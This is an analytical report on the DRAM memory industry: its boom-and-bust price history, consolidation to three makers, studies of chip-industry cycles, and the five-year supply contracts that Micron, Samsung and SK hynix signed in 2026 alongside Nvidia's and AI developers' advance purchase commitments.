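Bit growth has also slowed. Micron sold 70%, 56% and 59% more gigabits in its 2008, 2009 and 2012 fiscal years. Industry-wide growth was 40% in 2016 and 20% in 2017. Each of the big three makers expected about 20% for 2018, close to what Micron now forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Some of the early figures reflect Micron's gains from rivals, but those gains can't fully explain a drop from over 50% to about 20%.

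Slower bit growth makes downturns harder on the makers. If the price halves, a maker that sells 60% more bits that year loses 20% of its revenue (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). A maker that sells 20% more bits loses 40%, and one that sells the same number loses half. Fast bit growth used to offset part of the fall in prices, but that protection has largely gone. This is one reason Micron's revenue fell 49% in fiscal 2023, compared with 18% in fiscal 2009.

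### From about twenty makers to three

Intel started the DRAM industry in 1970 and left it in the 1980s, when it could not match Japanese makers' costs. In Lee's account, downturns repeatedly changed the industry's leaders. Japanese firms kept building when American firms cut investment in the slumps of the 1970s, and Samsung did so when Japanese firms cut back in the late 1980s and early 1990s. NEC led the 256-kilobit generation of chips, Toshiba the 1-megabit and Hitachi the 4-megabit. Samsung took the lead in 1992 and has mostly kept it.

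Entry became harder as fabs became more expensive. The smallest fab that could compete on cost took about $4 million to build in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004. Lee found no new entrant between 2000 and 2014.

The decisive shake-out began with a shortage in 2006. PC sales were stronger than expected, and Samsung had moved some DRAM lines to NAND, partly to supply Apple's iPod Nano. Every maker was profitable, and Microsoft's Windows Vista, due in January 2007, was expected to raise the memory in each PC. Makers rushed to build fabs for larger 300 mm wafers, which lowered the cost per chip. Taiwan's financial sector lent or invested about $25 billion in the island's DRAM firms, and Elpida announced that it meant to overtake Samsung.

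Vista disappointed, and by April 2007 contract prices, which makers negotiate with their large buyers, had fallen close to the cash cost of production. Makers kept expanding anyway, and Samsung's DRAM output in the second quarter of 2007 was 31% higher than a year earlier. The press called it a game of chicken, with each firm hoping the others would give way. The price of one common chip fell from a 2008 high of $2.29 to $0.58 in the fourth quarter, and another sold for less than the cost of its materials. Powerchip, Elpida and Hynix announced production cuts in September 2008, about a year and a half after prices neared cash cost.

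Forecasters were no better at predicting the market. In January 2008, as the market was turning, an analyst at the research firm iSuppli estimated that DRAM revenue had fallen by 3.95% in 2007 and predicted growth of 0.2% in 2008. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* reports that the final figure for 2007 was a 7% fall. The analyst's prediction for 2008 was also wrong.

Firms that had borrowed to expand ran out of cash when the banking crisis cut off new loans. Qimonda, a German maker, went bankrupt in January 2009 and defaulted on its promise to buy chips from Inotera, a Taiwanese manufacturer part-owned by Micron. Elpida survived on Japanese public money until February 2012, when it filed for bankruptcy with $5.6 billion of debt. Micron completed its purchase of Elpida in 2013. Most of the Taiwanese makers gave up or shrank to niches, which left Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as the main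 producers.

Lee proposed in 2015 that severe price cycles eventually end themselves, because each bust drives out weaker firms, high costs keep newcomers away, and the few survivors find it easier to hold back capacity. Stable DRAM prices since 2013 seemed to support this, but prices fell by about a third in 2016, rose by a record amount in 2017 and fell again in 2018–19. Recent falls are also larger relative to trend than they look, because the normal yearly decline has slowed from 33% to 12–15%. Micron's 52% price drop in fiscal 2009 left its prices 28% below the old trend, while the industry's 34% drop in 2016 left prices about 24% below the new one.

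The 2022–23 fall is the main evidence against Lee's prediction. With only three large makers in the market, Micron's quarterly revenue dropped 57% between mid-2022 and early 2023. In fiscal 2023 its gross margin was −9%, meaning it lost about 9 cents on every dollar of sales before paying for research or administration. Its margin was the same in fiscal 2009, during the industry's worst shake-out. These figures cover the whole company, including NAND, so they do not isolate DRAM.

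Having only three makers seems to have made downturns shorter and less likely to put companies out of business, but no shallower. None of the three failed in the downturn that followed the 2022 peak. Micron cut output within months of that peak, and its revenue began to recover after three quarters. By September 2023 prices had begun to rise, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023).

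The barriers to entry are not absolute either. The big three took about 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Estimates from a few years earlier put their share at more than 95%. Nanya, Winbond and PSMC, three Taiwanese firms that make older kinds of DRAM, took about 3%, and other makers took the remaining 10%. In 2018, IC Insights warned that buyers could flock to Chinese start-ups if those firms made competitive chips.

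### The search for a regular cycle

Tan and Mathews tested whether worldwide chip sales moved in cycles from 1976 to 2006. They removed inflation, seasonal patterns and random variation, then fitted a slowly changing trend with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. They treated deviations from this trend as the cycle and marked its peaks and troughs, ignoring any rise or fall that lasted less than three quarters.

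Tan and Mathews found downturns that lasted from 5 to 14 quarters, with an average of 9.4, and upturns that lasted from 6 to 13 quarters, with an average of 10. Peaks were 4.8 years apart on average, but individual gaps ranged from 3.75 to 6.75 years. A forecaster who relied on the average would have missed some peaks by a year or two, which is as long as many of the downturns. IC Insights' dating of six cycles between 1971 and 2002, which Tan and Mathews reproduce, gives lengths of three to seven years.

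The measured length of the cycle also depends on the method. Tan and Mathews found a four-year cycle in the same sales figures when they used Fourier analysis, which looks for the repeating wave that best fits the data. They counted ten cycles instead of six when they allowed rises and falls as short as five months. Slutzky and Yule's work suggests that the smoothing may also have added waves that weren't in the original data.

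To study what drives the swings, the two economists then used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent past of all the others. Their variables were chip sales, the output of 25 rich economies, chipmaking capacity, chip prices and processor speed. Capacity accounted for nearly 30% of the uncertainty in sales six quarters ahead, and the wider economy for about 90% nine or ten quarters ahead.

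Those percentages rest on very little data. The model covers 40 quarters, from 1994 to 2004, and five of those serve only as starting values. That leaves 35 observations to estimate the 26 coefficients in each equation, so an equation can fit the past closely even if the relationships it estimates won't hold in the future. The same kind of model in *Cyclical industrial dynamics in the global IT sector* (Tan, 2011) suggests that the share of capacity in use changes first, then sales, then prices.

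*Semiconductor industry cycles* (Aubry and Renou-Maissant, 2014) compared how well different models forecast chip sales outside the data used to fit them. Bayesian models, which start from prior assumptions that keep the coefficients from taking extreme values, forecast better than the unrestricted kind that Tan and Mathews used, as one would expect if the unrestricted models had too many coefficients for the data. *Investigating the semiconductor industry cycles* (Aubry and Renou-Maissant, 2013) found that sales and other industry variables, such as inventories and equipment orders, often influence each other, which makes it harder to identify one of them as the cause.

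These studies all cover the chip industry as a whole. For DRAM, Lee described a cycle of shortage and oversupply with "no identifiable periodicity". The eight downturns in the table partly support that, with gaps of 11, 5, 6, 4, 4, 3 and 4 years between their starting years.

The gaps between slumps depend on which slumps one counts and when one dates their start, though the last four gaps look like a four-year cycle. Patel and colleagues date the turn before the 2011–12 slump to the second half of 2010. Chip History counts a price collapse in 2005 as well as the one in 2007. With those changes, the recent gaps become 2, 3, 5, 3 and 4 years. Tan and Mathews found a 14-quarter downturn in chip sales from 1988 to 1992, the longest in their data, which falls inside the 11-year gap. A four-year cycle starting in 2022 would have put the next downturn in 2026, but DRAM prices were still rising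 at the end of that year.

### How much eight episodes can support

DRAM had eight downturns in the 42 years from 1985 to 2026, or about one every five years. If a downturn is equally likely to begin at any time, the chance that at least one begins in the next five years is about 61%.

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight downturns in 42 years. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one every 12 years to one every 2.7 years, so the chance of at least one downturn in five years could be as low as 34% or as high as 85%. The range would be narrower if downturns are more evenly spaced than chance would make them, but there are too few to show that.

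The time since the last downturn doesn't help much in predicting the next one, because there are few comparable cases. By late 2026, more than four years had passed since the 2022 peak. Only three of the seven gaps in the table lasted longer than four years, and they ended after 5, 6 and 11 years.

The DRAM industry also changed greatly over the eight episodes. Around 20 firms competed in the mid-1990s, and only the last three downturns took place after consolidation had reduced the main makers to three. PCs drove demand in the 1990s, while phones and servers drove it in the 2010s. AI data centres have never been the main source of demand in a downturn, and buyers had not previously signed binding contracts of about five years.

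The claim that every memory boom has ended in a bust is close to true by definition, because analysts recognise a boom by the fall that follows it. If demand rose and prices stayed firm for a long period, analysts could still call it a boom that has yet to end.

Micron's DRAM prices have fallen by half within a year at least three times. Downturns have continued since the industry shrank to three firms. Forecasters can infer little from a price collapse about how much memory shipped that year, because output has usually kept growing.

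### The upswing of 2025 and 2026

The present boom grew out of the last glut. According to Hutcheson's *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025), the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory in early 2023, and stocks returned to normal in 2024. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were planning to stop making DDR4, the generation before DDR5, and American tariffs in April 2025 gave them reason to expect weaker demand in the second half of the year. In May the spot price of DRAM, the price for immediate delivery, began to rise sharply. The shortage made DDR4 more expensive than the faster DDR5, and makers kept producing it.

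Prices for large buyers then rose too, with the cost of DRAM for AI servers roughly doubling in the first quarter of 2026, according to Deloitte (2026). Deloitte also cites TrendForce's figure that the industry's DRAM revenue grew 81% that quarter. It found that the number of bits shipped rose little, so nearly all of the growth came from price. The record price rise of 2017 was 47% over a whole year. That figure is an average for all DRAM, while the 2026 doubling covers a single type, but the difference is large enough that the current rise is very probably the steepest since at least 1978.

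Growth has slowed since then, but revenue is much higher. DRAM revenue rose 24.5% from the second quarter of 2026 to $192.6 billion in the third, according to TrendForce data reported by Evertiq. Deloitte puts 2025 sales of all memory, DRAM and NAND together, at $230 billion, so DRAM makers took in about 84% of that amount in three months.

| Maker | DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Change from second quarter | Share of market |
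|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $72.8 billion | +19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | $55.3 billion | +43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | $39.8 billion | +10.4% | 20.6% |
| All makers | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | 100% |

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the three largest DRAM makers will generate about $300 billion of free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) from DRAM in 2026. That is 65% more than they generated in the entire previous decade, including its slumps. It also reports that HBM, the memory in AI chips, sells for nearly the same price as conventional DRAM but costs about three times as much to make. Makers therefore earn more from conventional DRAM than from HBM, although TechInsights expects HBM's relative price to rise.

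Contract prices for conventional DRAM were the main source of the third-quarter growth. North American cloud companies had just signed multi-year agreements and then ordered more server memory on top of them. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expects contract prices to rise by 15–20% including HBM, and by 10–15% for conventional DRAM alone. It says the increases are getting smaller because PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay, and because price ceilings in the long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy.

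## From one-year agreements to five-year commitments in memory

The price ceilings come from a new kind of contract. Before 2026, the largest buyers did not depend on the spot market, but their negotiated agreements were short and they could drop them. The new contracts last about five years, and at Micron they give the buyer no right to leave.

### How makers sold memory before 2026

In a spot purchase, a buyer pays the day's price for chips that are ready to ship, and neither side owes the other anything afterwards. Smaller manufacturers and traders buy this way, as do larger companies that have run short of chips.

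Large buyers negotiate directly with the makers. The two sides agree on a "contract price" for everything the maker delivers to that buyer over the next month or quarter, and then they negotiate again. The word "contract" can mislead, because the price holds for three months at most.

Alongside these prices, makers and buyers signed what the industry called long-term agreements (LTAs). In August 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told an investor conference that the name was wrong. According to *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026), the old agreements ran for 12 months and did not oblige the customer to buy. A buyer could forecast that it would need 100 units over the year, then take and pay for only 60 if its sales weakened.

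Mehrotra was promoting the new contracts, so he had a reason to belittle the old ones. But the double ordering of the pandemic years fits his description, because buyers could not have planned to cancel their extra orders if the agreements had been binding.

The exact share of DRAM that makers sell at spot is hard to establish. Micron reports revenue by product and type of customer, not by form of sale, but its results suggest that the share is small. In the quarter to May 2026, 61% of its revenue came from its two data-centre units and 28% from the unit that serves phone and PC makers (Micron, 2026). Most of these customers are large companies that negotiate with their suppliers. The TrendForce figures for the third quarter of 2026 are also consistent with a small share, since contract prices, not spot prices, drove most of the growth in DRAM revenue.

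Spot prices for memory change daily and get the most attention in the news, but they cover a small part of the market. As more memory is sold under long contracts, a fall in the spot price will be an even weaker guide to what a cloud company pays.

Rising prices tend to shorten contracts, because a maker that expects to charge more next quarter would rather commit for one quarter at a time. To get five years of guaranteed supply, buyers therefore had to give up the right to cancel, accept minimum prices and hand over large sums of cash.

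### Four new clauses

Under a take-or-pay clause, the buyer must pay for an agreed volume of chips whether or not it takes them. A buyer that has committed to 100 units at $10 each and wants only 60 still owes $1,000.

A price band sets a floor and a ceiling. The buyer and the maker still negotiate a price as usual, but it has to fall between the two limits. The ceiling protects the buyer in a shortage, and the floor protects the maker in a glut.

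Makers also ask for money in advance, as either a prepayment or a deposit. A prepayment is part of the purchase price, paid early. A deposit is security that the maker holds during the contract and returns if the buyer meets its obligations. Press reports often call both prepayments.

Under rolling renewal, a buyer extends its contract by one year each year, so about five years always remain. For example, a buyer that signs in 2026 for supply through 2030 agrees in 2027 to extend the contract through 2031. A buyer that declines to extend is still committed for about four more years, so the maker would learn that its customer's plans had weakened well before the customer stopped buying.

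### Micron's first sixteen agreements

Micron has published more about its contract terms than its rivals have. In December 2025, Mehrotra told analysts that the multi-year contracts under negotiation were "very different from prior LTAs" but gave no details, according to Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Micron’s Q4 Earnings Call*. Micron provided details on 24 June 2026, when it announced that it had signed 16 of these contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements.

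Four of the customers are very large, three are medium-sized and nine are smaller companies in the car industry. Fortune describes all four of the largest as hyperscalers, but Mehrotra said only that the large customers include data-centre companies, according to the transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. Micron's own statements don't establish whether all four are hyperscalers, so it is unclear how much of the risk rests on a few cloud companies.

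The automotive agreements generally last three years, and the others typically run from 2026 to the end of 2030. Together they cover about 20% of the DRAM and a third of the NAND that Micron expects to sell over the period. Each sets a volume for every year.

Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said on a second call that day that customers had wanted to commit to more memory than Micron would promise them (AllMind AI, *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*). Micron's refusal to promise more makes it less likely that buyers have committed to more memory than they can use. But the customers' requests are weak evidence of how much they need, because buyers who fear a shortage have long asked for more than they need.

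It also means that most customers probably still buy some memory outside these contracts. A buyer that uses 100 units a year and has committed to 60 can cut its use by 40% before it has to pay for unused memory under take-or-pay terms. It would first cut whatever it buys at ordinary quarterly prices.

The largest agreements set a price band, with a floor that lasts the whole term. For products already on sale, the ceiling is the market price in the second quarter of 2026, which was a record. Micron and its customers still negotiate the price every quarter within the band, so the agreements are more flexible than the "rigid pricing terms" Fortune described. Several agreements have a fixed price or no band, and these account for a modest part of the revenue.

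The price ceilings protect buyers less as time passes, because they apply to existing products. Sadana said that newer products, such as DDR6 after DDR5 or the next generation of HBM, will carry a premium, and Mehrotra said the two sides would negotiate it later. A data centre built in 2029 will mostly use memory that was not on sale in 2026. This matters most for AI chips, which move to a new generation of HBM every year or two. A cloud company may therefore know how much HBM it will get in 2029, but not at what price.

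Micron has not published the floor prices. It said that its gross margin at those prices would be well above its best quarterly margin in any earlier cycle.

Fourteen of the 16 agreements have a defined price, and they guarantee about $100 billion in revenue even if customers buy only the minimum volume at the minimum price. S&P Global (2026) describes this as the least that Micron can legally enforce. It is the most reliable of the June figures, because accounting rules define it and Micron must report it to regulators every quarter. The only evidence for the remark about margins at the minimum price is Micron's own statement.

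Customers also agreed to provide $22 billion in security, about $18 billion in cash and about $4 billion in letters of credit (promises by a bank to pay if the customer does not). Micron had received only a few hundred million dollars by the end of May and expected about $10 billion more by early September.

Mark Murphy, Micron's chief financial officer, told analysts that the cash deposits were "not a prepayment". Micron returns the money over each agreement, mostly in the second half, and can spend it freely in the meantime, so the deposits resemble a loan from customers. Micron will have to repay most of the money between 2028 and 2030, and it expects the industry's supply to begin improving in 2028. If prices fell then, Micron would be repaying customers while its income shrank.

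The security comes to about 22% of the guaranteed revenue, or roughly one year of minimum purchases. Fortune reported that customers who walk away lose their deposits, but Sadana described stricter terms. The agreements have no cancellation clause, and if a customer fails to buy, Micron can deduct from the deposit and still pursue the customer for the rest.

### How low the floor is

UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri was puzzled by the $100 billion. Spread over the term, it comes to little more than $20 billion a year, and Micron had just forecast revenue of $50 billion for a single quarter. Mehrotra replied that the contracts cover about 25% of Micron's revenue and that actual sales would be much higher than the minimum.

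The two statements are consistent if the floor is far below the ceiling, and they allow a rough estimate of how far. The forecast implies revenue of $200 billion a year, and a quarter of that is $50 billion. The guaranteed $100 billion over the four and a half years to the end of 2030 is about $22 billion a year, or 44% of the $50 billion. Using Micron's actual revenue in the quarter to May ($41.5 billion) instead of the forecast gives 54%. Both percentages are too high if the committed volumes grow from year to year.

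Micron's remark about margins gives a lower limit for the price floor. In the quarter to May its gross margin was 84.9%, so production cost about 15% of the average selling price. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, put the previous peak margin at around 62%. If costs stay the same, Micron earns a 62% margin when its price is 40% of the mid-2026 level, and 70% when its price is half that level. A floor that keeps margins "well above" the old peak must therefore be more than 40% of the ceiling. Micron also expects its cost per bit of DRAM to rise, in which case the floor would have to be higher.

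Sankar guessed a floor of $700 for a 64-gigabyte server module that then sold for $1,500, or 47% of the selling price. Mehrotra would not confirm a price. The three estimates share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but a floor at roughly half the ceiling fits everything Micron has said.

### What each side pays when the price moves

Suppose a cloud company has agreed to buy 100,000 of these modules a year, with a price floor of Sankar's $700 and a ceiling of $1,500. Assume each module costs Micron $225 to make, in line with its average margin. The table shows the amounts for one year if the cloud company buys all 100,000.

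| Market price | Buyer pays without the contract | Buyer pays with the contract | Maker's gross profit without the contract | Maker's gross profit with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 (doubles) | $300 million | $150 million | $277.5 million | $127.5 million |
| $1,500 (unchanged) | $150 million | $150 million | $127.5 million | $127.5 million |
| $750 (halves) | $75 million | $75 million | $52.5 million | $52.5 million |
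| $375 (falls by three-quarters) | $37.5 million | $70 million | $15 million | $47.5 million |

If the price doubles, the buyer saves $150 million and the maker gives up the same amount. If the price halves to $750, it is still above the floor, so the band has no effect. On these numbers, the floor would not protect the maker's contract income from a repeat of Micron's 52% price fall in fiscal 2009, because it takes effect only once the price has fallen by 53%.

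If the price halves, the result depends on Sankar's guess about the floor. With a floor of $900, which would give Micron a 75% margin, the buyer would pay $90 million, $15 million more than at the market rate. The guess doesn't affect the result if the price doubles, because Micron has disclosed the ceilings.

On price alone, the buyers got the better terms. The ceilings protect them from any increase after the second quarter of 2026, while Micron is protected only if prices collapse. DRAM prices have kept rising since that quarter, so the ceilings are probably already holding the largest customers' prices below the market. Micron accepted these terms in exchange for guaranteed volume, at a time when even half the market price would have been very profitable.

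In an ordinary slump, the buyer's losses come from the volume clause. Suppose the price halves and the cloud company needs only 60,000 modules. It would spend $45 million without the contract but owes $75 million with it. It can recover the extra $30 million only if it can take the other 40,000 modules and resell them for $750 each.

In a deeper slump, reselling no longer covers the buyer's losses. At a market price of $375, the company owes $70 million and recovers $15 million by reselling the surplus, so its 60,000 modules cost $55 million, compared with $22.5 million on the open market. If many buyers resold at once, they would push the market price down further.

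### The September update

Micron had signed 26 agreements by its next results, on 30 September 2026. 鲍's *美光电话会* gives the main figures and a Chinese translation of the executives' remarks.

| | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Guaranteed minimum revenue | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Deposits and other security | $22 billion | $32 billion |
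| Share of Micron's revenue through 2030 | About 25% | More than 35% |

Micron signed ten more agreements without relaxing the security requirement, which was still about a fifth of the guaranteed revenue. Customers also began to ask for supply after 2030. Some contracts now run to 2031, and two existing customers extended theirs by a year. When Micron negotiated new prices, it started from current market prices, which were higher than in June, so the later contracts presumably have higher price ceilings than the first ones.

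About three-quarters of the revenue expected from the agreements has a defined price, usually a band. For the rest, Micron and the customer periodically negotiate at market prices. So the price terms apply to about 26% of Micron's revenue through 2030 (three-quarters of 35%), and about another 9% has a guaranteed volume but no guaranteed price. In June, Micron expected fixed prices or ceilings near the second-quarter level to cover about 40% of its revenue once it had signed all the agreements it planned.

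Spread evenly to the end of 2030, the guaranteed $150 billion is about $35 billion a year. That is only about 14% of Micron's current annual rate of sales, based on its revenue forecast of $61.5 billion for the quarter that followed. But if every customer paid the minimum, those payments alone would nearly match the roughly $37 billion Micron took in during fiscal 2025, its best year before this boom.

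Most of the agreements that Micron had signed by June outside the car industry end at the end of 2030, and so far only a few run longer. They give forecasters some information about demand until then and almost none about demand afterward.

Micron includes HBM in its long agreements with some customers, but it was still settling 2027 volumes and prices during 2026. By September it had agreed terms for most of its 2027 HBM, at prices well above those for 2026. The memory that most directly limits the number of AI chips is therefore still priced about a year ahead, even for customers with five-year commitments.

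### Samsung, SK hynix and Kioxia

By July 2026, the two Korean makers, like Micron, had just presented plans for agreements of about five years. The Korean makers' usual term had been three years as recently as 2025, according to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026).

Samsung plans to sell 60–70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity this way. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that by the end of July the company had signed five leading data-centre customers and was close to agreement with five more. Samsung did not name them, but people in the industry assume that the first five are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and that the second group, which Samsung described as AI customers, may include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom.

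Samsung's contracts renew on a rolling basis, so their end date should keep moving later, while most of Micron's agreements outside the car industry end in 2030. Samsung's contracts also include price floors for standard products and advance payments, about a quarter of which Samsung had already collected. The Korean press calls these prepayments but uses the same word for Micron's refundable deposits, so Samsung's may be either.

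SK hynix has completed negotiations with a little over ten customers, and it sells much of its HBM to Nvidia and a few other AI companies. Its contracts also usually run for five years, but it sets the price, deposit and structure separately for each customer and product. These differences make the contracts hard to assess from outside, and SK hynix has not published a minimum revenue figure comparable to Micron's.

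Kioxia, a Japanese company that makes NAND but not DRAM, wants long-term agreements to cover half of its 2028 output. Its contracts affect the price of data-centre storage but have little effect on the supply of HBM.

According to 박, buyers and makers across the industry reset prices once or twice a year, subject to a floor or a limit on how far the price can move. Micron negotiates more often, every quarter. Bank of America's analysts expect the contracts to make memory prices permanently less volatile. They think the contracts limit price falls while still letting makers charge the market price in a shortage, which would require a floor and no ceiling. Samsung's contracts may fit that description, but Micron's contracts with its largest customers have ceilings, so Micron has given up part of its gains in a shortage.

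### Why the coverage figures disagree

Published estimates of how much memory is under long contracts range from 20% to 75%, even for Micron alone, mostly because they count different things. In September, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cited people in the supply chain who put the share at about 60% of Micron's capacity, 70% for the two Korean makers and 50% for Kioxia. The Micron figure is far above the 35% that the company reported two weeks later.

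| Maker | Share | What it measures | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, June | About 20% of DRAM, a third of NAND | Volume over the contract term | Signed | Platform Aeronaut |
| Micron, June | About 25% | Revenue over the contract term | Signed | Platform Aeronaut |
| Micron, June | Half or more | Revenue | Planned | Platform Aeronaut |
| Micron, September | More than 35% | Revenue through 2030 | Signed | 鲍 |
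| Micron, September | More than 75% | 2027 output only | Committed by customers | 鲍 |
| Micron, September | About 60% | Capacity | Reported by the supply chain | Han |
| Samsung, August | 60–70% | Capacity | Planned | 박 |
| Samsung and SK hynix, September | About 70% | Capacity | Reported by the supply chain | Han |
| Kioxia, August | 50% | 2028 NAND output | Target | 박 |

Much of the difference comes from the years covered. Customers have reserved three-quarters of Micron's 2027 output, but a much smaller share of its output in 2030, when it will have more fabs. The 75% probably also includes ordinary one-year agreements, such as those for 2027 HBM, which guarantee nothing about later years.

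A contract's share of volume can differ from its share of capacity because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. If HBM were 5% of a maker's bits, it would use about 14% of its wafers (15 ÷ 110), so a contract for that HBM would count as 5% of volume and 14% of capacity. This could account for only part of the 25-point gap between Micron's 35% and the supply chain's 60%. The supply-chain sources may also have counted agreements that Micron had planned but not yet signed, since its target was half of revenue or more.

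Micron's figures for signed agreements are the most reliable, because the company reports the revenue behind them to regulators. The Korean figures are plans or second-hand estimates. In October, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) still gave 70% of capacity as the upper end and put the agreements at three to five years, so some buyers have evidently signed for less than five.

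Long contracts cover roughly 52% of the world's DRAM, assuming they cover 65% of Samsung's, 70% of SK hynix's and 35% of Micron's. This weights each maker by its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the Korean makers had signed only half of what those figures imply, the share would be about 30%. TrendForce's estimate that ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy is towards the top of that range.

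Most of the rest goes to phone and PC makers, smaller manufacturers and extra orders from the cloud companies, at prices that still reset every month or quarter.

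## Advance commitments for processors, packaging and rented computing power

The memory contracts are part of a longer chain of advance commitments. An AI developer reserves computing power from a cloud company, the cloud company orders chips, the chip designer books memory and factory capacity, and the factories order machines. Each firm commits money before its own customers have paid.

### Wafers, packaging and machines

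AI chip designers such as Nvidia and Google tell TSMC a year or more ahead roughly how many wafers they will want. TSMC plans its fabs around these forecasts and divides the capacity among its customers. The designers place firm orders later, and in a shortage they may pay a deposit to reserve their share.

Chip designers also book CoWoS packaging in advance. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, depends on TSMC for both wafers and packaging. In November 2026 Nvidia announced larger commitments to its suppliers, including work with Amkor and SPIL, which package chips for other companies.

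Some of these agreements reach well into 2028. The Taiwanese firm Kinsus makes substrates, the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the circuit board beneath it. It plans to expand its dedicated capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the extra capacity ready by the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement.

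Chipmakers also order their machines in advance. The scarcest are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK hynix has ordered about $8 billion of them for delivery by the end of 2027, the largest single EUV order any company has disclosed, according to TechInsights' *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet* (2026). TelecomLead's *SK Hynix signs $4.3 bn deal with ASML to procure EUV scanners* reports that its previous big contract, from 2021, was worth $4.3 billion over five years, so the new order means roughly five times as much spending per year. Orders like this are better evidence of future memory output than a maker's announced plans, because the maker has committed its own money.

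### Nvidia's purchase obligations

Nvidia publishes the total it has promised to pay suppliers for parts and capacity. That total grew almost eightfold in a year, while its revenue doubled.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue | Sources for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 | Boardroom Alpha |
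| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 | GraphicSpeak |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 | Shilov |

The first figure comes from a copy of Nvidia's finance commentary on Boardroom Alpha's website, the second from GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, and the third from Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

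Most of the July total came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026). If "most" means more than half, Nvidia had promised at least $140 billion for memory, close to the $150 billion minimum that Micron's 26 agreements guarantee from all its customers. The two totals may overlap, since a promise from Nvidia to Micron could appear in both companies' figures. Adding up commitments along the supply chain could therefore count some of the money twice.

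Higher prices account for part of the growth. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would go higher in 2027. So the number of chips Nvidia has secured parts for has grown by less than the dollar figures suggest.

How long Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments would last depends on how fast its sales grow. Nvidia spent about $29 billion on the goods it sold in the October quarter. If sales stayed at that level, the commitments would cover more than three years of production. However, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia has raised its growth forecast for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Revenue would then reach roughly $740 billion. At the profit margin Nvidia forecast in August, the goods sold would cost about $200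 billion, and the commitments would last a little under two years. Kress said that the largest parts fall within the first three years, which is consistent with planning for rapid growth.

Nvidia has already had to pay for parts it could not use. In early 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase obligations, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2025). The loss was about 1% of what Nvidia has now promised to spend, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if demand for all its chips weakened at once.

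### How AI developers reserve computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX has also begun renting out some of its data-centre capacity, including to Anthropic and Google.

Cloud companies rent out chips in several ways. On-demand customers pay an hourly list price and can stop at any time, but the provider may have no chips free when they need them. Spot customers get a discount on idle chips, but the provider can take them back at short notice. Customers who reserve capacity commit to a set amount for months or years and pay for it whether or not they use it.

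A developer that reserves 1,000 chips for three years at $3 per chip per hour owes about $79 million. If the hourly price soon drops to $2, a rival could rent the same number of chips over the same period for about $53 million. The developer would have paid $26 million extra for certainty of supply, much as a cloud company does when it signs a memory contract with a price floor.

The largest reservations cover data centres that cloud companies have yet to build. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. A week later it signed a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS). By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

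Some contracts specify electrical power instead of money. According to Nvidia, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030. OpenAI ran on 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt is about $25 billion for its previous-generation Blackwell systems and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so 12 gigawatts of a mixture of the two would bring it $300–480 billion. The planned commitments include intentions as well as signed contracts, so a forecaster should not treat all 12 gigawatts as binding.

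AI developers are growing faster than lenders will finance them, and Nvidia has started to back them with its own credit. It has offered up to $105 billion of credit support tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GraphicSpeak. Credit support generally means the supporter covers payments if the tenant can't. Nvidia is also backing nearly 2 gigawatts of capacity for another leading AI developer, which it did not name.

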